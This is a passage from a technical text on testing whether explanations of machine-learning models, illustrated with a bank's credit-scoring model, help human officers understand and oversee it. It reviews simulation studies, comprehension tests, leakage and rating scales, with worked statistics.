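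The study had too few experts for the differences between methods to mean much, and State and colleagues do not claim that their results generalise. The experts were also guessing what an average customer would understand. The experts' doubts are a reason to test such explanations on customers before relying on them for compliance.

### From a duty to a pass mark

Such a test needs a more precise requirement than "correctly interpret the output". A bank preparing for Article 14 could write one by naming four things:

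- **Reader:** credit officers who will oversee the model, after the bank's usual training.
- **Task:** answering ten questions about loan applications with the explanation in front of them.
- **Measure:** the share of officers who pass, meaning that they answer at least eight questions correctly.
- **Threshold:** at least 80% of officers pass.

The bank's requirement should specify both the reader and the task. Otherwise, the bank could test its data scientists instead of its officers, or simply ask officers whether they found the explanation clear. The ten questions should test the abilities that oversight requires, such as spotting a score based on wrong data.

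The threshold is still ambiguous when the bank tests only some of its officers. Suppose it tests a random sample of 40 out of several hundred. If 32 pass, the sample meets the 80% mark exactly. But 32 or more would pass about 30% of the time even if only 75% of all the officers could pass.

A one-sided binomial test deals with this by giving the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the true rate were exactly 80%. Lower true rates would make such a result rarer still. For k passes among 40 officers, the probability is

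P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(40, i) × 0.8^i × 0.2^(40−i), summed from i = k to 40,

where C(40, i) is the number of ways to choose i officers out of 40. For 36 passes it is about 0.076, which is above the customary limit of 5%. For 37 it is about 0.028. So 37 of the 40 officers, or 92.5%, must pass before the bank can rule out a true rate of 80% or less.

This is a demanding standard. If the true rate were 90%, a sample of 40 would reach 37 passes only about 42% of the time, so the bank would fail more often than not despite having officers well above the threshold. A regulator could put the burden of proof the other way round and fail the bank only when the result would be improbable at a true rate of 80%. The same sentence in a specification can therefore mean three different things:

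| Reading of "at least 80% of credit officers pass" | Passes needed out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The result does not rule out a true rate of 80% or more | 28 |
| At least 80% of the sample pass | 32 |
| The result rules out a true rate of 80% or less | 37 |

Oversight is meant to protect applicants, so the bank should have to show that its officers understand the output, which is a reason to require 37 passes and a larger sample. If the bank employs only 40 officers and tests them all, there is no sampling error and 32 passes are enough. The 80% threshold also needs to be justified, because if officers handle equal numbers of applications, up to a fifth of applicants could have their case reviewed by someone who failed the test, unless the bank keeps those officers off oversight until they pass.

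The main objection to a fixed threshold is that it encourages teaching to the test. If a launch depends on ten questions, managers have a strong incentive to drill officers on those ten. The pass rate then rises, but officers remain just as likely to miss a repaid debt in a real file. A bank could also reach the threshold by choosing easy questions.

This is a strong objection to a fixed set of questions, but the bank can change the questions and keep the threshold fixed. It could draw ten new questions for each test from a large pool of realistic applications, including some that the model scored wrongly. Officers who practised for such a test would be practising their work. The bank could also compare officers' test results with how many of the model's errors they catch in their daily work, and revise the test if those who pass catch no more than those who fail. Someone outside the team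 that wants to launch the model would have to write the questions, to prevent them from being too easy.

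## Testing understanding by what people can do

A bank that requires its officers to answer eight out of ten questions correctly must also decide what to ask. It could ask officers what the model will do, whether the model has made a mistake, or what an explanation leaves unanswered. Officers who do well on one kind of question may do badly on another, so what a pass shows about their understanding depends on which kinds the bank chooses.

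### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for new cases. A bank could run the test as follows:

1. An officer sees a past applicant's income and debt, together with an explanation, and guesses whether the model recommended the loan.
2. The officer finds out what the model recommended.
3. After ten or twenty such training cases, the officer predicts the output for new applicants, with no feedback and usually no explanation.
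4. The researcher counts the correct predictions and compares the result with chance.

If the model approves half of the applicants in the test, an officer who guesses will get half of them right on average. They would get 14 or more out of 20 right about 6% of the time, and 15 or more about 2%. An officer therefore needs at least 15 correct predictions to rule out guessing at the customary 5% limit.

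An officer can beat chance at predicting the model's outputs without understanding the model. If the model approves 70% of applicants, an officer who always answers "approve" scores 70%. Knowledge of lending can also raise the score. If the model is right about 85% of applicants, an officer who could tell exactly who will repay would predict 85% of its outputs without knowing how it works. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, blocked both shortcuts by balancing the test cases. For the bank, this would mean using equal numbers of correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct refusals and wrong refusals, so that the officer who knows who will repay would score only 50%. The drawback is that the test contains far more model errors than officers meet in their work.

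Counterfactual simulation starts from a case whose output the person already knows. Our applicant earns £40,000, owes £8,000 and scores 70. The officer sees an explanation of that score, then predicts the score the model would give if the debt were £30,000. The officer can read the answer from an ICE curve for debt, but not from SHAP values. Hase and Bansal chose the changes so that the output stayed the same in half of the cases.

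In either test, a score means little until the researcher knows how well people do without the explanation. As with the learned rules that Ai and colleagues tested, the benefit of an explanation is a difference:

benefit = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The two accuracies can come from different groups or from the same people at different times. Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward version, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for new cases, studied the same 16 cases again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar two-phase test of language models' explanations of their own behaviour. Testing the same people twice removes differences between groups, but studying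 the 16 cases again might have improved the students' predictions even without explanations. A control group that studied the cases twice and never saw an explanation would have shown whether it did.

Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, and predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71% without explanations. A method that showed the most similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points, from about 63%. No other method had a clear effect. Two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so these two results are weak evidence. The margins of error were around 10 points either way, so the study could have missed some methods that do help.

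An explanation can be correct and still fail the test, as one of their film reviews shows. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the altered version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", two other words changed, and the rating became negative. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's anchor method had explained the original rating by the presence of one word, "bittersweet". An anchor is a condition under which the output will stay the same, so this one gave readers no information about a review without that word. After seeing explanations from the various methods, people answered correctly only 7 times out of 13.

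A benefit near zero can mean that the explanation did not address the question, that readers could not use it, or that it lacked fidelity. Researchers have to vary fidelity deliberately to tell these causes apart.

### When an explanation gives away the answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed showing people a case with its explanation and asking them for the output. With SHAP values, people can get the output by adding the values to the average score. An average of 50, plus 17.5 for income and 2.5 for debt, gives 70. An officer could get every case right this way and still be unable to predict an applicant's score without seeing a chart. Researchers call this leakage. Hase and Bansal avoided it in their forward test by explaining only the training cases.

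Their remedy is less suitable for explanations written in ordinary language, which usually concern a single case. The sentence "The bank refused because the debt is too high" both explains the refusal and reveals it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept such explanations in the test and adjusted the score instead, because good explanations often reveal the answer and they did not consider this a fault. They estimated that about 85% of human-written explanations for a set of common-sense questions did so.

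Their method first sorts the cases by whether a reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the case. It then calculates the benefit separately for the explanations that leak and for those that don't, and gives the two results equal weight:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (benefit when the explanation leaks + benefit when it does not)

Suppose a bank gets these invented results for 100 cases:

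| Explanation | Cases | Correct without it | Correct with it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks the output | 80 | 60 (75%) | 80 (100%) | +25 points |
| Does not leak | 20 | 15 (75%) | 9 (45%) | −30 points |
| All | 100 | 75 (75%) | 89 (89%) | +14 points |

The adjusted score is (25 − 30) / 2 = −2.5, because explanations that did not reveal the output misled their readers. Without the correction, the benefit is 14 points, which would suggest that the explanations work.

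Something similar happened with a real model that explained its answers to the common-sense questions. Readers of its explanations predicted 92.31% of its answers, compared with 90.11% for readers of explanations written by people, so the model's explanations looked slightly better on accuracy alone. But the adjusted score was 14.73 for the human explanations and −1.31, indistinguishable from zero, for the model's.

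A language model stood in for human readers in this comparison, because the method requires predictions for thousands of cases. As a check, three of the researchers did the same task for 600 cases. Their judgements of whether an explanation leaked matched the model's in 78% of cases, but the correlation between how much an explanation helped the model and how much it helped them was only 0.29 on individual cases. Giving leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight causes a further problem when nearly all explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97% of the human explanations in a second dataset leaked, so the remaining 3% determined half of the score.

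Leakage still distorts results in newer tests. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) also used language models as readers. They replaced the names of the possible outputs with labels such as "Class 1" so that readers could not solve the task themselves. They then added a sham explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It contained no information about how the model worked, yet it outscored every genuine method in its category. Including a sham explanation is an easy safeguard that would work equally well in a study with people.

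The same experiments also showed a limit of balancing. When the names were visible, some readers matched more than 70% of the model's outputs after seeing only a description of the task, although the model had got half of the test cases wrong. They must therefore have made at least 40% of the model's mistakes themselves. Officers may well share some of a credit model's mistakes, so a balanced test still needs a group without explanations.

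### How people read feature attributions

Simulation scores show whether people predict correctly but not how they reach their predictions. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, investigated this by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs. Each case had five features. Some students saw signed bars, which showed how strongly each feature counted for or against an output. Others saw unsigned bars, which showed only the features that supported the model's output and did not reveal what that output was. The students used four strategies:

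| Strategy | What the person does | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Totals the evidence for each output and picks the larger total | Without signed bars, the person has to remember which way each feature pushes |
| Matching on highlighted features | Looks at the features with the longest bars and recalls cases with similar values | It works only if the bars pick out the features that matter in both cases |
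| Matching on favourite features | Relies on the same few features every time and ignores the explanation | It misses cases that other features decide |
| Reading the bars alone | Looks for patterns in the lengths of the bars and ignores the feature values | The same pattern can accompany opposite outputs |

The last strategy is the most clearly mistaken. In credit scoring, income could be the main reason for approving one applicant, because it is very high, and for refusing another, because it is very low. The income bar would be the longest in both cases, so an officer who had learned that a long income bar means approval would wrongly expect the second applicant to be approved.

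Everyone who saw signed bars added them up. Those who saw unsigned bars reasoned in more varied and often weaker ways, and some students became confused and stopped using the bars.

Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online, using models that predicted incomes, forest types and wine quality. In each session, participants worked through ten training cases with feedback, then made 18 predictions with explanations and 18 without. A comparison group never saw explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

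| Task | Never saw explanations | Signed bars: shown in test | Signed bars: removed for test | Unsigned bars: shown in test | Unsigned bars: removed for test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4 | 85.8 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.7 |
| Forest type | 58.0 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 61.7 | 58.6 |
| Wine quality | 61.3 | 83.8 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 69.1 |

The forest results show how much leakage can inflate a score. Participants were right 94.7% of the time when they could see signed bars, a benefit of almost 37 points. Once the bars were removed, they did no better than people who had never seen an explanation. They had learned to read the chart but had learned little about the model. Rawshan and colleagues write that training with explanations led to lasting learning, but their significance tests support this in only one of six comparisons, the one for unsigned bars and wine.

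Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of each strategy to infer which ones the online participants used. Three of the models are based on the theory that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones, and that recent cases come to mind more easily. The fourth, for adding up, uses recalled cases to fill in any missing signs. They then checked which model best matched each participant's answers. When unsigned bars were on screen, 37–39% of participants appeared to be adding up and 22–35% ignoring the bars. Those who added up did significantly better on all three tasks than those who ignored the bars.

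The strategies were inferred from 18 answers at a time, and random guessing best fitted the answers of about 14% of participants. For people who saw signed bars, a small neural network also did better than the strategy models on a measure that penalises complexity. The link between strategies and scores is therefore less certain than the scores. The scores may also overstate how well ordinary readers would do, because Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display.

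### Simulating a model and catching its mistakes

For officers who oversee a model, being able to predict its outputs is useful mainly if it helps them notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports an early series of experiments with 3,800 participants, found that it may not help them do this. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features, and they either saw its coefficients or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and, apart from one unusual case, the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

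Participants first studied 10 apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Because the outputs were prices, the researchers measured how well participants simulated the model by the size of the error, |m − u|, where m is the model's prediction and u is the participant's guess at it.

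People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model had the smallest errors. Those who saw all eight coefficients had the largest, larger even than those of people who saw none. Transparency therefore helped only when there were few coefficients to take in. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect of complexity among 1,000 people who worked out the outputs of simple models. The more operations a model required, the less accurate people were, both on new inputs and on "what if" questions about a changed input.

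The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who did not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary US levels. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly in either experiment.

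Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In a fourth, participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. Both results are consistent with information overload. A bank could apply the same remedies by asking officers to assess an applicant before showing them the score, or by flagging unusual combinations of income and debt.

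These participants were lay people working with a simple model, and the finding about errors comes from one or two strange apartments. Still, the results are enough to show that a good simulation score does not guarantee good oversight, because the two-feature group was the best at predicting the model and the experiments showed no sign that this helped them catch its errors.

### Questions that the explanation cannot answer

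Simulation tests what people know about a model. Comprehension questions test whether they have read the explanation correctly, which includes recognising what it does not say. An officer looking at our applicant's SHAP values might face two questions:

- **Within scope:** Which feature raised this applicant's score the most above the average? (Income.)
- **Out of scope:** Would the score rise if the applicant's debt increased? (Cannot tell from this explanation.)

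Without a "cannot tell" option, an officer who misreads +2.5 as a reason to borrow more looks the same as one forced to guess.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people questions of both kinds. The participants read explanations of models that estimated the risk of a chronic disease, and judged whether statements about them were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanations were a chart of how important each feature was to the whole model, a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied, a counterfactual, and the model itself, which was either a decision tree or a logistic regression. These models are simple enough to explain with perfect fidelity, so any misreading came from the reader or the presentation.

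People understood the chart and the map best, but they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. For example, participants judged a statement that the map's two features were the most influential of all seven. The map cannot show this, because the other five never vary. Participants who accepted or rejected such statements were more confident than those who correctly answered that they could not tell. A test with only questions that the explanations could answer would have favoured the two explanations that misled people most.

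In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked for the reasoning behind such errors and tried to correct it. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine treated the steepness or shape of an ICE curve as a sign of how important the feature was to the current score. Our applicant's case shows why this is a mistake. The curve for debt falls sharply to 18 at £30,000, but the applicant owes £8,000, and debt's SHAP value is only +2.5. Four of the nine made the opposite mistake and used feature attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed.

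Showing participants several kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably help them understand. Some misread one chart and then used a second to confirm their misreading. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people what they had misread.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and presents an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group got only the explanation and a short note about it. A second used a limited chatbot that pointed out when a question was outside the explanation's scope but offered no alternative, and a third used the full version. After practising on two applicants, everyone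 answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot, four within the explanation's scope and six outside it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation and questions | Explanation only | Limited chatbot | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all questions | 49.3 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| SHAP, within scope | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| SHAP, out of scope | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
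| ICE, all questions | 40.1 | 49.2 | 72.0 |
| ICE, out of scope | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

For ICE curves, users of the full chatbot also did 13.4 points better on the within-scope questions than people with only the explanation.

The overall scores are hard to interpret on their own. "Cannot tell" was the right answer to six of the ten questions, so someone who always chose it would score 60% without looking at a chart. That is more than either explanation-only group scored, and almost as much as the limited chatbot's users scored with SHAP. The overall SHAP scores also appear to contain an error. The separate scores for the four within-scope and six out-of-scope questions give totals of 44.3% and 71.6% for the first and third groups, not 49.3% and 76.0%, though the order of the groups is the same either way.

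The separate scores are much more informative. Someone who always answered "cannot tell" would get every out-of-scope question right and every within-scope question wrong. If the chatbots had merely made people more cautious, the within-scope scores should have fallen, but for SHAP they rose by about 12 points. With ICE curves, people scored 16.4% on the out-of-scope questions. They would have done better by guessing at random, since four of the six questions offered only three or four answers. These participants were confidently drawing conclusions that the curves did not support.

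It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the chatbots' corrections, because chatbot users spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and were told to find out what the explanation could and could not show. Some of the questions suggested to them also closely resembled those in the test. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because their users spent similar amounts of time and received the same instructions. On out-of-scope questions, users of the full version scored 16 points higher for SHAP and 26 points higher for ICE, which is good evidence that people learn the limits of an explanation better when they also see where to find the answer.

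A bank that uses questions like these should set a separate pass mark for each type. With a single pass mark of eight out of ten, an officer could pass by correctly answering all six out-of-scope questions but only two of the other four.

### Which abilities the tests reach

None of these tests covers all six abilities that Speith and colleagues distinguished: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing.

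| Test | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicting outputs for new cases | Whether the person knows why the model gives an output or whether the output is reasonable |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predicting the effect of a given change | Whether the person can find a change that achieves a goal |
| Correcting the model's mistakes | Assessing outputs | Whether the person can trace a mistake to its cause |
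| Within-scope questions | Recognising what the explanation shows | How the model behaves beyond what the explanation shows |
| Out-of-scope questions | Assessing the limits of the explanation | Whether the person could find the answer elsewhere |

The easiest gap to close is testing whether people can intervene. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation asked people to change an input so that the model would give a different output. Hase and Bansal instead asked people to predict the effect of ready-made changes because that was easier to do on a large scale. A bank could ask applicants to propose an income and a debt that together reach a score of 75, then check their answers by running them through its own model.

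Explaining takes more work, because people have to put their reasoning into words and a researcher has to judge what they say. The interviews by Xuan and colleagues lasted 70 to 90 minutes each, but they revealed mistakes that a score would have hidden. One participant, for example, ranked the features from an ICE curve and took a SHAP chart as confirmation. That person would give the right ranking for the wrong reason if the two charts agreed, and a wrong ranking if they differed.

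Of these tests, correcting the model's mistakes is the closest to a credit officer's job. The others are proxy tasks, since an officer sees the score and doesn't need to predict it. The bank could therefore base most of its ten questions on applications the model scored wrongly, for example because it counted a repaid debt. It would also have to include applications the model scored correctly, or officers could pass by objecting to every score.

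## Questionnaires and rating scales

Tests like these need a working model, realistic cases and someone to mark the answers. Asking officers whether they understood the explanation is much quicker. But a single question is unreliable, because one officer may take "understood" to mean that the wording was clear, and another that they could predict the next score. Psychologists therefore use scales, which are sets of statements, called items, about the same thing. People usually rate each item from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the researcher adds up or averages the ratings, so an odd reading of one item has less influence on the result.

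### How researchers build a scale

Researchers start with many more items than they expect to keep. In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) took 33 items from older questionnaires, wrote seven more, and merged overlapping ones until 32 were left. They then asked 13 XAI experts how relevant each item was, and kept the 18 that at least ten experts considered relevant. This kind of review checks content validity, meaning whether the items cover what the scale is supposed to measure. Experts can overlook their own jargon, so it also helps to test the wording on ordinary readers.

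Once enough people have rated the items, researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group suggests a factor, an underlying characteristic on which people differ. Suppose officers who know what "existing debt" covers also tend to understand its units, while their views on whether the bank should use it vary more independently. Researchers would then find two factors. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor, and researchers drop items that load weakly on every factor or strongly on more than one.

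Some of these groupings may have arisen by chance in the sample. Confirmatory factor analysis therefore tests whether the structure found in the first analysis also fits ratings from new people.

A scale must also be reliable, which means that it gives consistent results. The usual measure of consistency between items is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with M items,

α = M / (M − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores).

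In this invented example, four officers rate an explanation on three items. The variance is the average squared distance from the column's mean.

| Officer | I understand it | It has enough detail | It is useful for my work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 16 |

The item variances add up to 6, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 6/16), or about 0.94. It is high because officers who give one item a high rating tend to do the same for the others, which raises the variance of the totals to 16. If the items were uncorrelated, that variance would be only 6 and alpha would be 0. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7.

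Alpha is easy to over-interpret. It rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is a modest 0.3, three items give an alpha of about 0.56 and eighteen give about 0.89. Alpha also cannot show that people's ratings are true. Officers A and B may both feel sure they understand a SHAP chart because they misread it in the same way.

### Three scales for explanations

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and defines satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) introduced the System Causability Scale, which adapts a popular questionnaire about whether software is easy to use. It has people rate how well explanations help them understand causes in the context of their work. The XEQ scale, by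 Wijekoon and colleagues, covers a whole series of explanations, such as a chatbot's answers to an applicant's questions about a refusal.

| Scale | Items | Sample item | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction | 8 | The explanation "has sufficient detail" | 35 practitioners judged the items; 8 volunteers rated explanations |
| System Causability | 10 | "I could change the level of detail on demand" | One doctor rated one tool |
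| XEQ | 18 | "The experience helped me understand the reliability of the AI system" | 13 experts judged the items; 238 people rated explanations |

The evidence for the first scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86, but it apparently comes from the practitioners, who judged whether the items belonged in the scale rather than rating an explanation. The volunteers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. The scale has eight items worth at most 5 points each, for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors.

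There is even less published evidence for the System Causability Scale. Holzinger and colleagues illustrated it with a doctor's ratings of a heart-disease risk calculator. The ratings added up to 43 out of 50, a score of 0.86. This is easy to misread as a percentage, but the lowest possible score is 0.2 rather than 0. All ten statements are also favourable, so someone who agrees with everything gives the explanation full marks.

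XEQ is the best tested of the three. Participants imagined they were choosing courses as a student or applying for welfare, and looked at either a good or a deliberately poor series of explanations. The good series averaged about 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones about 58, a clearly significant difference. Alpha was 0.956, and when 35 people repeated the questionnaire four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.76.

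Wijekoon and colleagues group the items under learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, but their exploratory analysis found a single dominant factor. They report loadings for the four-part structure but no measures of fit. A bank should therefore use the total score and give little weight to the separate scores for the four parts.

### Rating features before a model exists

These scales assess explanations that already exist. A low score shows that something is wrong but not what to change, and by then the developers have already trained the model. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) asks people about the model's features instead. It gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many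 things. People can rate features like these before the bank trains a model, and the bank can then favour the ones that readers of its explanations understand.

The scale measures how well people think they understand what a feature means and why it might help to predict the outcome. Rossberg and colleagues drew up items from earlier research, then revised them with six experts, five lay people in two focus groups, and a pilot with 89 people, which left 28 items. They then recruited 1,440 adults from six English-speaking countries, each of whom rated three of nine features used in lending, medicine and hiring, such as debt and total cholesterol. They used the ratings from half of the participants for the exploratory analysis and those from the other half for the confirmatory one.

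The scale has two versions because numbers, unlike categories, have units. Each has two factors, and the second factor has the same three items in both.

| Factor | Numerical features (8 items) | Categorical features (9 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and measurement | Knowing what the feature measures and what it represents; understanding its units; telling high values from low; being able to find a definition | Knowing what the feature represents; understanding its possible values, their order and how someone assessed them; being able to verify the category; needing no support |
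| Relation to the outcome | Thinking that the feature should be used, is important, and is a fair influence | The same three items |

The confirmatory analysis produced these fit figures:

| Measure | Target | Numerical | Categorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| TLI | At least 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| RMSEA | At most 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.079 |

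CFI and TLI compare the two-factor structure with one in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is a near-perfect result. SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the correlations that the structure implies and the actual ones. RMSEA also measures misfit, but takes account of how much the structure tries to explain:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))),

where χ² is the overall misfit and N is the number of ratings. The degrees of freedom, df, are the correlations left over after the analysis has estimated the structure. Eight items have 28 correlations between them, and the structure uses up nine numbers (eight loadings and the correlation between the factors), which leaves 19. With χ² = 210.957 and N = 1,198, RMSEA is 0.092.

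The numerical version therefore misses one target. The χ² test also rejects an exact fit for both versions, which is common with large samples. Rossberg and colleagues argue that RMSEA is too strict when there are few degrees of freedom and people answer on a five-point scale. This is plausible, since the other figures are good and a one-factor structure fit far worse, with an RMSEA of 0.320. Reliability was also high, with McDonald's omega, an alternative to alpha, between 0.84 and 0.92. The analysis treated each person's three ratings as independent, but loadings and fit hardly changed when the researchers kept only one rating per person.

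The content of the scale is more doubtful than its statistics. One focus-group participant suggested asking whether a feature was fair, for example whether a mortgage lender should use postcodes. Rossberg and colleagues decided against this because fairness is not part of understanding, yet the final scale includes an item about fairness. Someone who knows exactly what a postcode is but objects to its use would give it a lower score. The focus groups also led to the item "I know how a change in the feature's value would change the outcome", which came closest to measuring the ability to predict, but neither final version includes it. The second factor seems to measure approval at least as much as understanding, so a bank should report the two factors separately.

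Rossberg and colleagues also did not check the ratings against what participants knew. A participant could give "debt" the highest rating and still think it excludes car loans.

### Using the ratings to choose features

In July 2026, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, used ratings from 54 people to choose features for models. Accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points, but they did not ask users about the resulting explanations. They did so in a follow-up that October, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, which worked as follows:

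1. About 30 people rated each feature in two public datasets. One dataset serves to predict which customers will leave a phone company, and the other to predict who smokes from medical measurements.
2. An algorithm ranked the features by how much they helped a random forest, and the researchers kept the top nine for customers and the top eight for smokers.
3. From these, they chose the five features with the highest understandability scores. For comparison, they also chose the five most informative features regardless of the ratings.
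4. They trained a random forest on each set of five, calculated SHAP values for ten cases per dataset, and turned the values into sentences with a template.

For smokers, the understandable set included age and weight in place of serum creatinine and GTP, two blood measurements.

Favouring understandable features barely changed accuracy. For the customer model, balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, was 75.25% with the understandable features and 75.35% with the informative ones. For the smoker model, it was 75.54% and 75.40%. The customer model with understandable features identified slightly fewer of the people who left, 80.39% compared with 82.35%.

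However, both models in each comparison had only five features. With all 24 features, random forests averaged 83.1% on the smoking data, even without tuning. Keeping explanations short therefore seems to have lowered the score on that data by seven or eight points, and choosing understandable features did not lower it further.

The researchers then asked 59 people to rate explanations on a ten-item questionnaire with scores from 10 to 50. Explanations with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for customers and 0.08 points higher for smokers, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.171 and p = 0.851). For customers, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.5 points to a gain of 2.5, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. For smokers, the interval ends at a gain of about one point, so any benefit on this questionnaire is probably small.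 Rossberg and colleagues point out that nobody had validated the questionnaire.

Another 60 people saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for customers and about 71.5% for smokers, both significant results. A direct choice is more sensitive than a rating because it removes differences in how generously people rate. In the questionnaire, such differences between participants accounted for 55% of the remaining variation for customers and 80% for smokers. The choices are good evidence that people prefer these explanations but weaker evidence that people understand them better, because they may just prefer familiar words. Rossberg and colleagues suggest measuring comprehension next.

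### The illusion of explanatory depth

The main objection to all these instruments is that people overrate their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower scores. The overestimation was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This matters for research on AI explanations, which are often about mechanisms.

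The wording of the question may be part of the cause. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" can also mean "How do I use this?", so people may rate their ability to use a device when the researcher means its mechanism. People may also mistake what they can easily look up for what they know, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests. An officer with a SHAP chart on the screen could easily make this mistake.

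Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion on AI explanations and found that people's ratings of their own understanding consistently fell once they had to apply it, according to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies.

How much people overrate their understanding varies with the reader and the explanation, so a bank cannot rely on ratings to compare two explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a study in which AI novices benefited less from explanations than experts did and were more prone to illusory satisfaction. In the study of disease-risk models by Xuan and colleagues, the two explanations that misled people most were also the ones they found easiest to understand, so choosing by ratings would have favoured them.

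Ratings can also understate how much people's understanding has improved. Most participants in *Better Together?* (2024) gave their understanding the same rating before and after they saw explanations of an AI system, but said in interviews that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a higher standard the second time.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) found a similar mismatch among 288 people who decided on loan applications with different kinds of AI support. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature-based explanations. Yet exploratory analyses linked counterfactuals to more accurate decisions and, when the AI was right, to less mental effort. The link with accuracy is tentative because it did not reach the stricter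 threshold Cau and Spano set for their main analysis.

### When ratings are the right measure

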